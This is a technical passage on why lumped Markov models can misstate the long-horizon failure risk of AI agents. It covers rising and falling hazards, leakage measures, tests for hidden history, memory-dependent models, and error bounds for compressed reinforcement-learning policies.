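Of the two ways of still working after t steps, having degraded is t/9 times as likely as having stayed sound. The agent is therefore degraded with probability t/(t + 9), as noted earlier, and its true hazard is

$$h(t)=0.1\cdot\frac{t}{t+9}.$$

After fifty safe steps, the probability of failure on the next step is about five times the model's constant 0.0166. The risk is higher after a long safe history because the agent has had more time to degrade.

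Checking the model at the logged horizon is nearly circular, so the close match between its failure probability of 0.080 and the observed rate of 0.081 is almost no evidence that the hazard is constant. By construction, the observed rate is the estimated hazard times the average number of working steps in the logs, 4.91. The model's failure probability is the same hazard times the model's own average number of working steps, 4.84. These two averages are always close when few runs fail. Any agent that fails in 8.1% of five-step runs would produce a model that gives between 0.079 and 0.084, even if every failure came at the first step or every failure came at the last. Counting failures separately for each step would show that the hazard rises from 0 at the first step to 0.010, 0.018, 0.025 and 0.031 at the next four. Tests for hidden history build on comparisons of this kind.

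### A hazard that falls

Suppose that half of a company's agents never fail and the other half fail with probability 0.1 per step. Agents never change from one kind to the other, and the logs do not record which kind each agent is. A model that merges the two kinds with equal weights has a hazard of 0.05 per step and gives a failure probability of 0.40 by step 10. The true probability is half of 1 − 0.9^10, or 0.33. By step 50 the model gives 0.92, while the true probability is just under 0.50, which it can never exceed because half of the agents never fail.

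Here the true hazard after t safe steps is

$$h(t)=0.1\cdot\frac{0.9^t}{1+0.9^t},$$

which falls from 0.05 at the start to 0.026 after ten steps and 0.0005 after fifty. No individual agent becomes any safer. The risky ones fail and drop out, so the agents still working are increasingly the safe ones.

Checking the model at the logged horizon doesn't reveal this error either. Five-step logs of these agents give an estimated hazard of 0.045 per step. The resulting model predicts a failure probability of 0.206 within five steps, close to the true 0.205, but its prediction of 0.90 within fifty steps is far too high. So a model can pass this check and still be far too optimistic or far too pessimistic about long runs.

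Reliability engineers observed this effect decades ago. *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (2007) describes Proschan's study of the times between failures in a fleet of aircraft. Each plane's data fitted a constant failure rate, but when he pooled the planes, a test rejected a single shared rate (p = 0.007) in favour of one that seemed to fall. Pooling an agent's logs across users, tasks or software versions can have the same effect if these differ in risk.

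However, a falling hazard does not prove that the agents differ. After a heart attack, patients' death rate is very high and then drops sharply. Aalen and Gjessing (2001), in *Understanding the Shape of the Hazard Rate*, contrast two explanations. Some patients may be much frailer than others from the outset, or all patients may start close to death, with the survivors moving away from it as they recover. *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026) notes that, in a model of falling childhood mortality, survival data for a whole population cannot distinguish between the two kinds of explanation.

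When an operator restarts an agent, it matters whether agents differ permanently or each one starts in a dangerous condition and recovers. If they differ permanently, an agent that has worked safely for fifty steps is probably a safe one and stays safe after a restart. If each one starts in a dangerous condition, a restart brings the danger back.

### When averaging overstates or understates the risk

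In both examples, the hazard is a weighted average. Let f(s) be the probability of failing at the next step from state s, and w_t(s) the probability that an agent still working after t steps is in s. Then

$$h(t)=\sum_{s\in W}w_t(s)\,f(s).$$

Technion's *Hazard Rate Functions* (2005), a course note on service times, uses the continuous-time version of this formula. The individual risks f(s) stay fixed, so the hazard changes only when the weights change.

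Selection and movement inside the block both change the weights. Agents in dangerous states fail more often, so the survivors are more likely to be in safe states. If V is the variance of f(s) under the current weights, this selection lowers the hazard by V/(1 − h) in one step. Movement inside the block can raise or lower the hazard. After nine safe steps, the degrading agent is equally likely to be sound or degraded, and its hazard is 0.05. In the next step, selection lowers the hazard by 0.0026 and further degradation raises it by 0.0053, so it rises to 0.0526. The company's agents never move between states, so only selection changes their weights and their hazard can only fall.

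The shape of the hazard determines the direction of the error. Suppose an analyst estimates a constant hazard from T-step logs, with enough data to ignore sampling error:

- If the true hazard rises throughout, the merged model understates the failure probability at T steps and at every longer horizon.
- If the true hazard falls throughout, the merged model overstates the failure probability at T steps and at every longer horizon.

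The proof of the first statement compares the probabilities of still working after t steps. On a logarithmic scale, the model's curve is a straight line, while the true curve drops ever more steeply. Both start at the same point, so the true curve begins above the line and can cross it only once. If it had not crossed by step T, the real agent would work for at least as many steps on average as in the model. The earlier check showed that each failure probability at T is the same hazard times the average number of working steps, so the real agent would also fail at least as often as the model by step T. This contradicts the true curve still being above the line. The crossing therefore comes at or before T, and from then on the true survival probability is lower. The same argument with the directions reversed covers a falling hazard.

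The error can have the opposite sign at horizons shorter than the logs. In the table for the degrading agent, the model's risk estimate is too high at one step and too low from five steps onwards. Averaging is therefore unsafe for long-horizon claims about agents that wear out, accumulate errors or fill up their memory.

The same agent can have a rising or a falling hazard, depending on where it starts. Aalen and Gjessing consider a process with five working states in a row, where only state 1 borders on failure. The process moves away from failure at a rate of 1.5 and towards it at a rate of 1. The hazard rises if the process starts in state 5, rises and then falls if it starts in state 3, and falls from an initial value of 1 if it starts in state 1. In all three cases it approaches 0.037, because the distribution of the survivors over the five states approaches a fixed one, the quasistationary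 distribution. A process that starts in that distribution has a constant hazard, and a merged model with matching weights is exact. The exactly lumpable agent from earlier is an example, with a quasistationary distribution split evenly between sound and degraded.

Analysts cannot safely extend the trend in their logs beyond the logged horizon. In one of Technion's examples, half the customers finish quickly and the other half pass through two stages in sequence. If finishing represents failure, the hazard starts at 1, falls to about 0.43 after two units of time and then climbs towards 0.67. Logs that end after two units show only the fall, so assuming a constant hazard afterwards would seem cautious, even though the hazard rises. *The LR1 Lifetime Distribution* (2026) proves that every mixture in one family has a hazard that falls at first and eventually rises.

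### Why the weights depend on the data

Because the estimated weights reflect how often the logged runs visited each state, they change whenever the runs do. The length of the logs alone makes a large difference for the degrading agent:

| Length of logs | Weight on r | Estimated hazard | Model, 5 steps | Model, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.0166 | 0.080 | 0.567 |
| 10 | 0.288 | 0.0288 | 0.136 | 0.768 |
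| 20 | 0.409 | 0.0409 | 0.188 | 0.876 |
| 50 | 0.493 | 0.0493 | 0.223 | 0.920 |
| True value | | | 0.081 | 0.966 |

Longer logs improve the fifty-step figure and spoil the five-step one. No single hazard gets both right.

The starting distribution has a similar effect. If half of the five-step logs start with the agent already degraded, the estimated hazard is 0.0545 instead of 0.0166, although the agent and its environment are the same.

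A change of policy can alter the weights even if the risk from each state is unchanged. Suppose retraining makes the agent degrade with probability 0.2 per step instead of 0.1. A sound agent still cannot fail at the next step, and a degraded one still fails with probability 0.1. But the agent now spends 30% of its first five steps degraded, so the estimated hazard rises to 0.030. An analyst who kept the old model would report a five-step failure probability of 0.080 when the true value is 0.147. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* therefore replaces fixed weights with a distribution over the block's states that depends on both the policy and the history.

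Logs that continue past the point of failure can also be misleading. *Markov state models revisited* (Aristoff, Webber and Zuckerman, 2026) studies merged models of molecular simulations and gives an example solvable by hand. A particle moves along a row of eight positions. At each step it goes left, goes right or stays, each with probability 1/3, except that at either end it stays with probability 2/3. Neighbouring positions form four blocks. The particle starts in the first block, and its arrival in the last block can represent failure.

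In a single run that continues indefinitely after reaching the last block, the particle visits all eight positions equally often, so weights estimated from visit counts are equal within each block. In runs that stop at the last block, no particle returns from that block, so the particle spends more time in the left half of the second block than in the right half, in a ratio of 12 to 9. In the third block the ratio is 6 to 3. The true probability of moving from the third block into the last is therefore 1/9 on average, whereas the continuing run gives 1/6. With equal weights, the merged model gives a mean time to failure of 36 steps instead of the correct 60.

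More data from the endless run would not help, because the error comes from using the wrong kind of run. Aristoff and colleagues derive an exact formula for the error in the mean time to reach the target. It shows that a wrong transition probability adds most to the error when the process often visits the block where it occurs, and when it shifts probability towards blocks with a very different remaining time to the target.

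They recommend counting transitions in runs that restart from the source each time they reach the target. This gives the exact mean time to failure for any partition, but not the probability of failure within a fixed horizon. A complete run of the degrading agent averages ten steps in each of c and r, so c and r get equal weight and the hazard is 0.05. The model's mean time to failure is then 20 steps, which is correct, but its five-step failure probability is still 0.226 instead of 0.081.

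The choice of starting points can even remove a real danger from the model. *Data-driven memory-dependent abstractions of dynamical systems* (Banse, Romao and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a system with two blocks, a and b. Whenever the system crosses from a to b, it lands on a thin line inside b and returns to a at the next step. From everywhere else in b, it stays in b. Randomly sampled starting points will almost never fall on that line, so the estimated probability of moving from b to a is zero. If returning to a meant failure, the model would assign zero risk to a system that fails every time it crosses.

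### Measuring leakage

One measure of leakage is the conditional mutual information between the next block and the earlier blocks, given the current one. It is the average reduction in uncertainty about the next block, usually in bits, that an observer gains by remembering the past. Leighton and Lynn (2025), in *Decomposing Non-Markovian History Dependence*, split it by how far back the observer looks. Let I_k be the extra information from the block k steps before the next one, once the observer knows all the blocks in between. I₁ is what the current block tells, and the leakage is

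$$I_2+I_3+I_4+\dots$$

Each term is zero or positive, and all of them are zero for a Markov chain. The split can reveal dependence that simpler statistics miss. For example, if the next state is usually 1 when the last two states differ and 0 when they agree, knowing only one of those two states doesn't help predict the next, so I₁ = 0 and all the information is in I₂.

Geiger and Wu show that, for a process whose statistics do not change over time, the total leakage equals the modelling error, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence rate of the merged process from its best Markov model. A safety model with permanent failure does not fit this setting directly, because the agent eventually stays in F and the long-run leakage rate is zero however badly the model describes the working agent. An analyst has to average over the logged steps before failure instead.

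In the five-step logs of the degrading agent, knowing how long the agent has been working removes only 6% of the uncertainty about whether it will fail next (0.0073 of 0.122 bits per working step). Yet the model built from these logs gives a failure probability that is wrong by 0.40 at fifty steps.

Mutual information does yield a bound at the logged horizon, through a standard result called Pinsker's inequality. If a run has N working steps on average and the leakage is I per working step, in natural units (bits times 0.693), then

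$$|q-p|\le\sqrt{N I/2}.$$

The bound for the five-step logs is 0.11, which is larger than the failure probability. The measured information gives no bound for longer horizons, or for runs from another policy or starting distribution, because it is an average over the histories in the logs.

Averages also hide rare events, and failures are usually rare. If one history in a million leads to certain failure at the next step and all others to none, the leakage is about 0.00002 bits. Leighton and Lynn saw a related effect in recordings of 45 fruit flies, whose behaviour they reduced to two states, "active" and "inactive". At steps of a hundredth of a second, the flies hardly ever changed state and their behaviour looked nearly Markov. At longer steps, it depended much more on the past, most strongly when steps were around seven seconds long. Low leakage per step may therefore mean only that the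 steps are short.

A finer partition does not always reduce the leakage. *Information theory for dimensionality reduction in dynamical systems* (2023) describes a system in which a model with four values leaked more than a model with two. Geiger and Wu explain that leakage cannot decrease steadily as the partition gets finer, because it is zero both when all states share one block and when every state has its own, and it can be positive in between.

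The other measure is the spread. For a block B, it is the largest total variation distance between the next-block distributions after any two histories that end in B. The spread does give a bound for every horizon it covers. Suppose it is at most δ in every block, and each row of the merged model is an average of the true next-block distributions. The model's row is then within δ of the truth after every history. By linking the model's moves with the agent's, as for ε-bisimilar states, one gets

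$$|q-p|\le1-(1-\delta)^k$$

for failure within k steps. *Information State Embedding in Partially Observable Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the same principle for teams of agents that compress their histories. If predictions from the compressed history are close enough to predictions from the full one in every case, the error in expected reward stays bounded over the whole horizon.

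The spread is never larger than the difference between the block's states, and it can be much smaller. For the exactly lumpable agent with an even starting split, the states differ by 0.1 but the spread is zero. For the degrading agent, the spread is 0.031 over the first five steps and 0.084 over fifty. The resulting bounds, 0.14 and 0.99, are valid but loose.

A model that uses only the current block makes the same prediction whatever the history, so for at least one history its error is at least half the spread. *Active Neural Matter* (2026) applies this to workflows built from AI models. In one experiment, the state recorded which text excerpts the system had received but not their order. Different orders led to output distributions at least 0.75 apart in total variation, so any model based on that state has an error of at least 0.375 for some order.

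The spread is a maximum over all possible histories, but logs contain only some of them. The five-step logs cannot show that the hazard later approaches 0.1. An interval model avoids this problem because its limits cover every state of the block.

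## Tests for hidden history, and models with memory

Logs that record only blocks can show that a merged model has lost the Markov property, but only with a suitable test. Some standard tests barely detect the degrading agent's rising hazard, and others don't detect it at all. When a test does find a dependence on the past, the usual fix is to include the last few blocks in the state.

### The Chapman–Kolmogorov test

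Chemists who simulate proteins face the same problem as safety analysts. They divide a molecule's possible shapes into blocks and estimate the probability of moving between blocks over a fixed interval, the lag time τ. The result is called a Markov state model. If the blocks really form a Markov chain with fixed probabilities, the matrix for k intervals must equal the k-th power of the matrix for one:

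$$T(k\tau)=T(\tau)^k.$$

This is the Chapman–Kolmogorov equation. An analyst can estimate both sides from the same data, counting moves over k intervals for the left side, and counting moves over one interval and multiplying for the right. *Coupled and Hidden Degrees of Freedom in Stochastic Thermodynamics* (2020) notes that a violation is enough to rule out a Markov process.

Take the five-step logs of the degrading agent, with k = 2. The only entry that matters is the probability of moving from W to F:

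| Steps used for the one-step estimate | Two-step failure, counted directly | Two-step failure, from the squared matrix |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.0338 | 0.0329 |
| Only those that also start a two-step window | 0.0338 | 0.0262 |

The first comparison nearly passes because its two sides use different data. A two-step window cannot start at the last step of a log, which is when the agent is most likely to be degraded. The one-step estimate includes that step, which raises the hazard from 0.0132 to 0.0166 and hides most of the discrepancy. In a related calculation, Nüske, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Markov State Models from short non-Equilibrium Simulations*, leave the end of each simulation out of their one-step counts so that these cover the same starting points as the two-step counts.

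Matching greatly increases the test's power, which is its chance of detecting a real violation. To detect the violation four times out of five at the usual 5% significance level, an analyst needs roughly 300 runs with matching and about 12,000 without it. Both numbers rise when failures are rarer. If a degraded agent failed with probability 0.001 per step instead of 0.1, even the matched test would need more than 20,000 runs. Passing the test on a few hundred logs is therefore weak evidence that the merged model is right.

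Prinz et al. (2011) consider it unreliable to test only τ against 2τ, since small errors over short times can grow over long ones. They recommend testing every multiple of τ for which there are data. The two-step test misses the memory in the earlier example, where the next block is usually 1 if the last two differ and 0 if they agree. If "usually" means with probability 0.9, then in the long run every entry of the one-step and two-step matrices is ½, so the test passes exactly. But after three steps the process is in its original block with probability 0.82, whereas the cubed matrix gives 0.5.

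Prinz et al. also advise choosing one set of states and a well-defined starting distribution, instead of comparing every entry of a large matrix. For the degrading agent, the natural choice is the probability of having failed within a given number of steps from the start of a log. After two steps, this probability is 0.033 in the merged model and 0.010 in the logs. At the full length of the logs, the two are almost equal, for the reason given in the previous section. Very long horizons hardly reveal the difference either, because both probabilities approach 1.

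Chemists often respond to a failed test by choosing a longer lag time. In one simulation by Prinz et al., a particle moves between two valleys. A model with two blocks fails the test at a lag of 100 steps, but gives good results at 500 and excellent ones at 2,000. The longer lag helps because where the particle started within its valley then has little effect on where it ends up. A model with six blocks, most of them near the ridge between the valleys, passes at a lag of 100.

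The degrading agent never recovers, so a longer lag doesn't help. With a lag of five steps, its probability of failing in an interval starts at 0.081, rises to 0.199 in the second interval, and approaches 0.410.

### Tests that compare longer and shorter histories

A more direct approach tests whether earlier observations help predict the next one. The survey *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that for logs of observations and actions, the Markov property amounts to a set of conditional independence statements. Given the current observation and action, earlier ones must carry no further information about what comes next. *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (2020) is an early test of this property.

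Later tests train a forward model to predict the next observation from the current one, and a backward model to predict the previous observation. The tests multiply the two models' errors and average the products. If the process is Markov, errors in predicting the past are unrelated to errors in predicting the future, so the average should be close to zero. The survey describes a version that combines the models so that the bias from either model alone largely disappears.

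*Assessing Markov Property in Driving Behaviors* (2025) applies a test of this kind to driving data. It repeats the test with longer and longer histories and accepts the first length at which the test does not reject the Markov property. This rule is a problem for safety work because a test with too little data rarely rejects anything, so the less data an analyst has, the shorter the memory the rule is likely to select. Longer histories also make the test harder, because the models must condition on many variables at once.

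For the degrading agent, these tests fail however much data there is, because the hazard depends on how long the agent has been working, which the previous block does not reveal. If the current block is W, the previous block was W too, so the backward model makes no errors and every product is zero. Tests also fail if they compare a first-order model, which uses only the current block, with a second-order model, which also uses the previous one. Both models give the same hazard when fitted to the same steps, so the first-order model scores better on the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC), which penalise extra parameters.

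*Measuring the Unmeasurable* therefore pairs an AIC comparison with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the actual end times of runs with those the model predicts. The second test can reveal a hazard that drifts. If either test fails, the paper recommends splitting the logs into more uniform groups before pooling the counts.

How an analyst scores the mismatch also matters. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) infers a sequence of hidden regimes from runs of reasoning models and applies the Chapman–Kolmogorov test to it. The score is the overall difference between the squared one-step transition matrix and the two-step matrix, divided by the overall size of the two-step matrix. For most reasoning models, the inferred sequences score well below shuffled versions of themselves, and a first-order model usually has the best BIC.

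That reasonably supports a general description of the regimes, but such a score would be a poor safety check. If an agent rarely changes block, both matrices are close to the identity matrix and the score is small whether or not the past matters. For the degrading agent, even the matched comparison gives a score below 0.01, although the squared matrix understates the two-step failure probability by 22%.

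### Making recent blocks part of the state

A model with memory ℓ uses the last ℓ blocks as its state. For ℓ = 2, the pair (A, B) can move to (B, A) or (B, B), but not to (A, A), because the second block of one pair must be the first block of the next. With n blocks, the model has up to n^ℓ states and n^(ℓ+1) transition probabilities. It is still an ordinary Markov chain, so the usual recursion gives its failure probability.

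Sometimes a short memory is exact. A chain is ℓ-lumpable if, for every starting distribution, the merged process is a Markov chain of order ℓ with the same transition probabilities. Ordinary lumpability is the case ℓ = 1. Geiger and Temmel (2012), in *Lumpings of Markov chains, entropy rate preservation, and higher-order lumpability*, give an example with two states in block A and two in block B:

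| From | To first state of A | To second state of A | To each state of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First state of A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 and 0 |
| Second state of A | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 and 0.4 |
| Either state of B | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.375 and 0.375 |

The first state of A never leads directly to B, while the second does so with probability 0.5, so the partition is not ordinarily lumpable. But the previous block determines the probability of being in each state of A. If the process was already in A, it is now in the first state with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4, whichever state it was in before, so it moves to B next with probability 0.2. If it has just come from B, those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and it moves to B next with probability 0.1. The current and previous blocks are therefore enough to determine the probabilities for the next one.

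Under Geiger and Temmel's general criterion, a chain is ℓ-lumpable exactly when an observer who knows the last ℓ blocks could not predict the next block any better by also knowing the precise state at the start of that window. The calculation uses only the chain's long-run distribution, but the result holds for every starting distribution. The criterion applies only if every state can reach every other, so a model with permanent failure needs a restart added first.

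However, Geiger and Temmel cite a result by Gurvits and Ledoux that chains with exact finite memory are "nowhere dense" among all chains, so small changes in the probabilities typically destroy the property. One exception depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities. If the starting block and the following ℓ − 1 blocks can never come from more than one sequence of states, the observer knows the exact state.

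When no finite memory is exact, one can look for the closest model of a given order. Geiger and Wu measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence rate, the average information lost per step by using the model instead of the true merged process. The best model of order ℓ simply uses the true probability of each next block given the last ℓ. Its remaining error is

$$H(Y_{\ell+1}\mid Y_1,\dots,Y_\ell)-\bar H(Y),$$

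where the first term is the uncertainty about the next block given the last ℓ blocks, and the second is the uncertainty given the entire past. In the notation used earlier for leakage, this equals I_{ℓ+1} + I_{ℓ+2} + …, the information in blocks that the model has forgotten. More memory can therefore never increase this error, although it may still worsen the failure probability at a particular horizon.

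The best partition can also depend on how many past blocks the model uses. Geiger and Wu choose partitions by how well the last ℓ blocks predict the next one. They tested this on a maintenance model in which a machine wears out in stages, maintenance undoes the latest stage, and repair follows failure. Their search found a meaningful partition when it used two past blocks but not when it used one, because a single block had more than one likely successor.

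### Computing with a memory-dependent model

The 2025 method of Banse and colleagues turns this idea into an approximation with an error bound. It has four steps:

1. From a long run of the system, estimate the probability of each next block given the last ℓ blocks.
2. From the actual starting distribution, calculate the probability of every possible sequence of the first ℓ blocks.
3. Multiply these probabilities by the transition matrix k − ℓ + 1 times, to reach step k.
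4. Add up the probabilities of all sequences that end in the same block, and spread each total over the states of that block in their long-run proportions.

The result approximates the distribution over all states at step k. With j = k − ℓ + 1, its total variation distance from the truth is at most the smaller of

$$D_0+\tfrac12(m\,e\,\delta+r)\,\frac{1-e^{\,j}}{1-e}\,C\qquad\text{and}\qquad e^{\,j}\,C.$$

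Here, e is a number below 1 that measures how slowly the effect of the system's starting conditions fades. D₀ is the error in the starting distribution, and C, which is at least 1, grows with the difference between that distribution and the long-run one. The blocks reproduce the system's m slow patterns of behaviour with an error of at most δ, and r is an upper bound on the contribution of all faster behaviour.

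The first bound grows with the horizon because each step adds a new error, while the second shrinks because the model and the real system settle into the same long-run distribution. Neither is tight, and Banse and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds often exceed 1, which makes them uninformative.

Their experiments use a point in a plane that drifts slowly towards the centre while random noise pushes it around. For this system e is 0.995 and C is about 2.6, so the second bound falls below 1 only after about 190 steps, but the experiments stop at 100.

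The measured errors are more encouraging. With 25 cells, raising the memory from one to two and then to three reduced the error at most horizons. A second experiment compared two models that each need 531,441 transition probabilities (729² = 81³). One had 729 cells and no memory beyond the current cell, and the other had 81 cells and a memory of two. The model with fewer cells and more memory was more accurate.

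Part of the difference in this comparison may come from sampling error, because both models were estimated from a run of 100,000 steps, which is less than one observed move for every five probabilities being estimated. The fine grid also covers only a small square around the centre, where the point spends about a sixth of its time in the long run. Most of the extra cells are in a region the point soon leaves, so a better-placed grid might have done better.

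For safety models, the larger problem is the assumption of ergodicity. The system must settle into the same long-run distribution wherever it starts, and every sequence of ℓ blocks must have positive probability in that distribution. If failure is permanent and certain to happen eventually, the long-run distribution puts all its probability on F. The sequence W, W then has probability zero, and the chance of failure after it is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero. Restarting the agent after each failure avoids this, but the bounds then apply to the restarted system, in which being in F at step k is no longer the same as having failed by step k.

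### When no fixed memory is enough

The degrading agent's hazard after t safe steps is 0.1 × t/(t + 9), which keeps rising towards 0.1 but never reaches it. A model with memory ℓ can assign different hazards to the early steps, because its window still includes the start of the run. Once the agent has been working for ℓ − 1 steps, the window contains only W, so the model assigns the same hazard to every later step.

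Fitting such models to the five-step logs gives these results:

| Memory ℓ | Hazard once the window contains only W | Failure within 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0166 | 0.567 |
| 2 | 0.0208 | 0.644 |
| 3 | 0.0246 | 0.700 |
| 4 | 0.0278 | 0.742 |
| 5 | 0.0308 | 0.775 |
| True value | rises towards 0.1 | 0.966 |

With a memory of five, the model reproduces the logs exactly but underestimates the fifty-step risk by 0.19. Longer logs would help, but for any ℓ, a model with memory ℓ assigns a single value to hazards that differ by up to 0.9/(ℓ + 8). Reducing this spread to 0.01 requires a memory of 82 steps, and reducing it to 0.001 requires 892. With only W and F, such a model is still small because few histories are possible, but with 25 blocks that can follow one another freely, even a memory of three requires 390,625 probabilities.

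Banse and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that an exact description of a system may need infinite memory. They increase the memory length ℓ step by step and stop when the latest model is close enough to an earlier one. They measure closeness by the probability of sequences that one model allows and the other rules out, which suits systems whose main errors are impossible sequences. In one of their examples, the system always returns to block a one step after crossing into b, and a memory of two removes every false sequence and restores the missing return.

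The measure ignores differences in the probabilities of sequences that both models allow. For the degrading agent, the models with memory two and three allow exactly the same sequences, so the procedure stops at ℓ = 3 at the latest. The chosen model gives a fifty-step failure probability of 0.700, and the stopping rule does not detect the problem.

### Adding a state variable instead

If the operators can run a health check that shows whether the agent is degraded, adding this fact to the block gives the original three-state chain, which is exact at every horizon. Short logs also become much more useful, because a thousand five-step runs contain about 815 steps from the degraded state, enough to estimate its failure probability of 0.1 to within about 0.01. Even with an estimate of 0.09, the model would give a fifty-step failure probability of 0.957, close to the true 0.966. Without the health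 check, the model with a memory of five gave 0.775 from the same logs.

The extra variable works better because the transition probabilities from c and r are constant, so what the analyst learns from young agents also applies to old ones. A step counter reproduces the hazard at every logged step but contains no information about later steps.

Memory is still useful when nobody knows which variable is missing, or when the existing logs don't include it. It works best when a few recent blocks reveal the hidden fact, as in the earlier example of the point on a circle, where knowing that the point has just left A₁ rules out an immediate return.

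There is also a way to use the whole history without storing it. For the degrading agent, everything the past reveals is contained in one number, the probability p that the agent is now degraded. After another safe step, this becomes

$$p'=\frac{0.1+0.8p}{1-0.1p}.$$

Starting from p = 0, the formula gives 0.1, then 0.18, and so on towards 1, and the hazard is always 0.1p. Here the formula comes from known transition probabilities, whereas Nüske and colleagues estimate related models, called observable operator models, from one-step and two-step counts. These models can correct the bias caused by starting simulations away from equilibrium, even with short lag times. But Nüske and colleagues warn that they are harder to interpret than Markov state models and less stable when data are limited. Their theory also assumes that the simulated system would eventually reach an equilibrium, which is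 again uninformative when failure is permanent.

A health check that is sometimes wrong brings back some of the history dependence. Two bad readings in a row are stronger evidence of degradation than one, so the latest reading alone is no longer enough. *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how noisy observations in general lose the Markov property even though the underlying system keeps it. An analyst with an imperfect check can combine both repairs by adding the reading to the block and keeping the last few readings as memory.

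## Compressed models of policies trained by reinforcement learning

Interval models need a mathematical description of the environment, and most merged models need someone to choose the blocks. For many trained policies, neither is available. Delgrange and colleagues use neural networks to learn the blocks from the agent's experience. Training also produces a small model of the environment and a simplified copy of the policy, and a model checker can calculate how often the copy fails in the small model. The method's error bound limits the average error over the states that the copy usually visits, so the small model can still be wrong about a rare danger.

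### The parts of the compressed model

The method starts with a trained policy and a simulator of its environment. The states may be continuous, such as the position and angle of a pole balanced on a cart. From recorded steps, the program learns:

- an encoder φ, which turns each state into a string of bits, the latent state;
- a latent transition model P̄, which gives the probability of each next latent state, and a latent reward model R̄;
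- a distilled policy, which imitates the original policy but receives only the latent state as input;
- if the actions are continuous, a small set of latent actions and a decoder that turns each of them into a real action.

The encoder defines the partition, each latent state is a block, and the latent transition model under the distilled policy is the merged model. A 9-bit encoder allows 512 blocks. Some of the bits copy the state's labels, so safe and unsafe states never share a block.

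The distilled policy can't behave differently in two states of the same block, which meets one of the two conditions for a partition to stay lumpable after retraining. The other condition may fail because the environment may still respond differently in the two states, so the model needs an error bound.

The theory builds on DeepMDP, a framework that Gelada and colleagues introduced in 2019 for learning compact representations of states. DeepMDP has global losses, which cover the entire state space, and local losses, which average over the states that a policy visits. Global losses are often infeasible to measure, and DeepMDP's training method for the local ones assumes a deterministic environment. Delgrange and colleagues kept the local losses and extended the theory to stochastic environments, discrete latent states and discounted failure probabilities.

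### What the losses guarantee

Run the distilled policy in the real environment for a long time, and let ξ be the share of steps it spends in each combination of state and action. The two local losses are averages over ξ:

$$L_R=\mathbb E_{\xi}\big|R(s,a)-\bar R(\phi(s),a)\big|,\qquad L_P=\mathbb E_{\xi}\,d_{TV}\big(\phi P(\cdot\mid s,a),\,\bar P(\cdot\mid\phi(s),a)\big).$$

The first compares real and modelled rewards. In the second, φP(· | s, a) is the distribution over latent states after one real step from s, and P̄ is the model's prediction. The tolerance ε of an ε-bisimulation bounds the mismatch for every related pair of states, whereas L_P is the mean mismatch.

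Let Q_F(s, a) be the discounted failure probability when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the distilled policy, and let Q̄_F be the same quantity in the latent model. Delgrange and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb E_{\xi}\big|Q_F(s,a)-\bar Q_F(\phi(s),a)\big|\le\frac{\gamma L_P}{1-\gamma}.$$

The proof compares the two values over one step. In an unsafe state both values are 1, so there is no error. In a safe state, they can differ because the model predicts the wrong next block, which contributes at most γ times the total variation distance, or because the model's value for the correct next block is wrong. If E denotes the error averaged over ξ, the first source contributes at most γL_P to E. The second contributes at most γE, because ξ is a long-run distribution and the next state therefore has the same distribution as the current one. Hence E ≤ γL_P + γE, and solving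 for E gives the bound.

The corresponding bound for discounted reward is

$$\mathbb E_{\xi}\big|Q(s,a)-\bar Q(\phi(s),a)\big|\le\frac{L_R+\gamma K_V L_P}{1-\gamma},\qquad K_V=\min\Big(\frac{R^*}{1-\gamma},\,\frac{K_R}{1-\gamma K_P}\Big).$$

All three constants in K_V describe the latent model under the distilled policy. R* is the largest absolute expected reward in any latent state, K_R is the largest difference in expected reward between two latent states, and K_P is the largest total variation distance between the next-state distributions of two latent states. The theorem holds if rewards lie between −½ and ½, the encoder preserves labels, and the environment is ergodic.

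To apply this to the degrading agent, suppose operators restart it in the sound state c after each failure. It then spends 10 of every 21 steps in c, 10 in the degraded state r and 1 in F. Suppose also that the encoder puts c and r in one block, and that the model fails from there with probability 0.05 per step. The prediction is then off by 0.05 in both states, and L_P is 0.048. With γ = 0.9, the average error is 0.12 and the bound on it is 0.43.

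For a single state, the guarantee is weaker. The error in state s is at most the average bound divided by ξ(s), the share of steps that the agent spends there. Likewise, the discounted failure probabilities of two states with the same latent state differ by at most

$$\frac{\gamma L_P}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac1{\xi(s_1)}+\frac1{\xi(s_2)}\right).$$

### Estimating the losses from samples

Measuring the total variation distance at one state directly would require returning the agent to exactly that state many times and recording where it goes. Delgrange and colleagues use one observed successor per step instead, and average the probability that the model gave to all the other latent states:

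$$\hat L_P=\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big[1-\bar P\big(\phi(s_{t+1})\mid\phi(s_t),a_t\big)\Big].$$

The expected value of this estimate is never below L_P. The estimates of both losses are within ε of their expected values with probability at least 1 − δ (a PAC bound) if the number of steps satisfies

$$T\ge\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

The experiments use ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.005, which requires 33,424 steps. This number does not depend on the number of latent states or coordinates, which is a large advantage over grids of regions.

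The final bound needs far more data, because it multiplies the sampling error by γ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a margin of 0.01 in the loss adds 0.99 to the bound on the failure error. Reducing this contribution to 0.01 takes about 330 million steps. A single sample size that covers reward as well is

$$T\ge\frac{\ln(4/\delta)\,(1+\gamma K_V)^2}{2\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2},$$

which adds a margin of ε to the estimated bound for reward and γε/(1 + γK_V) to the one for failure.

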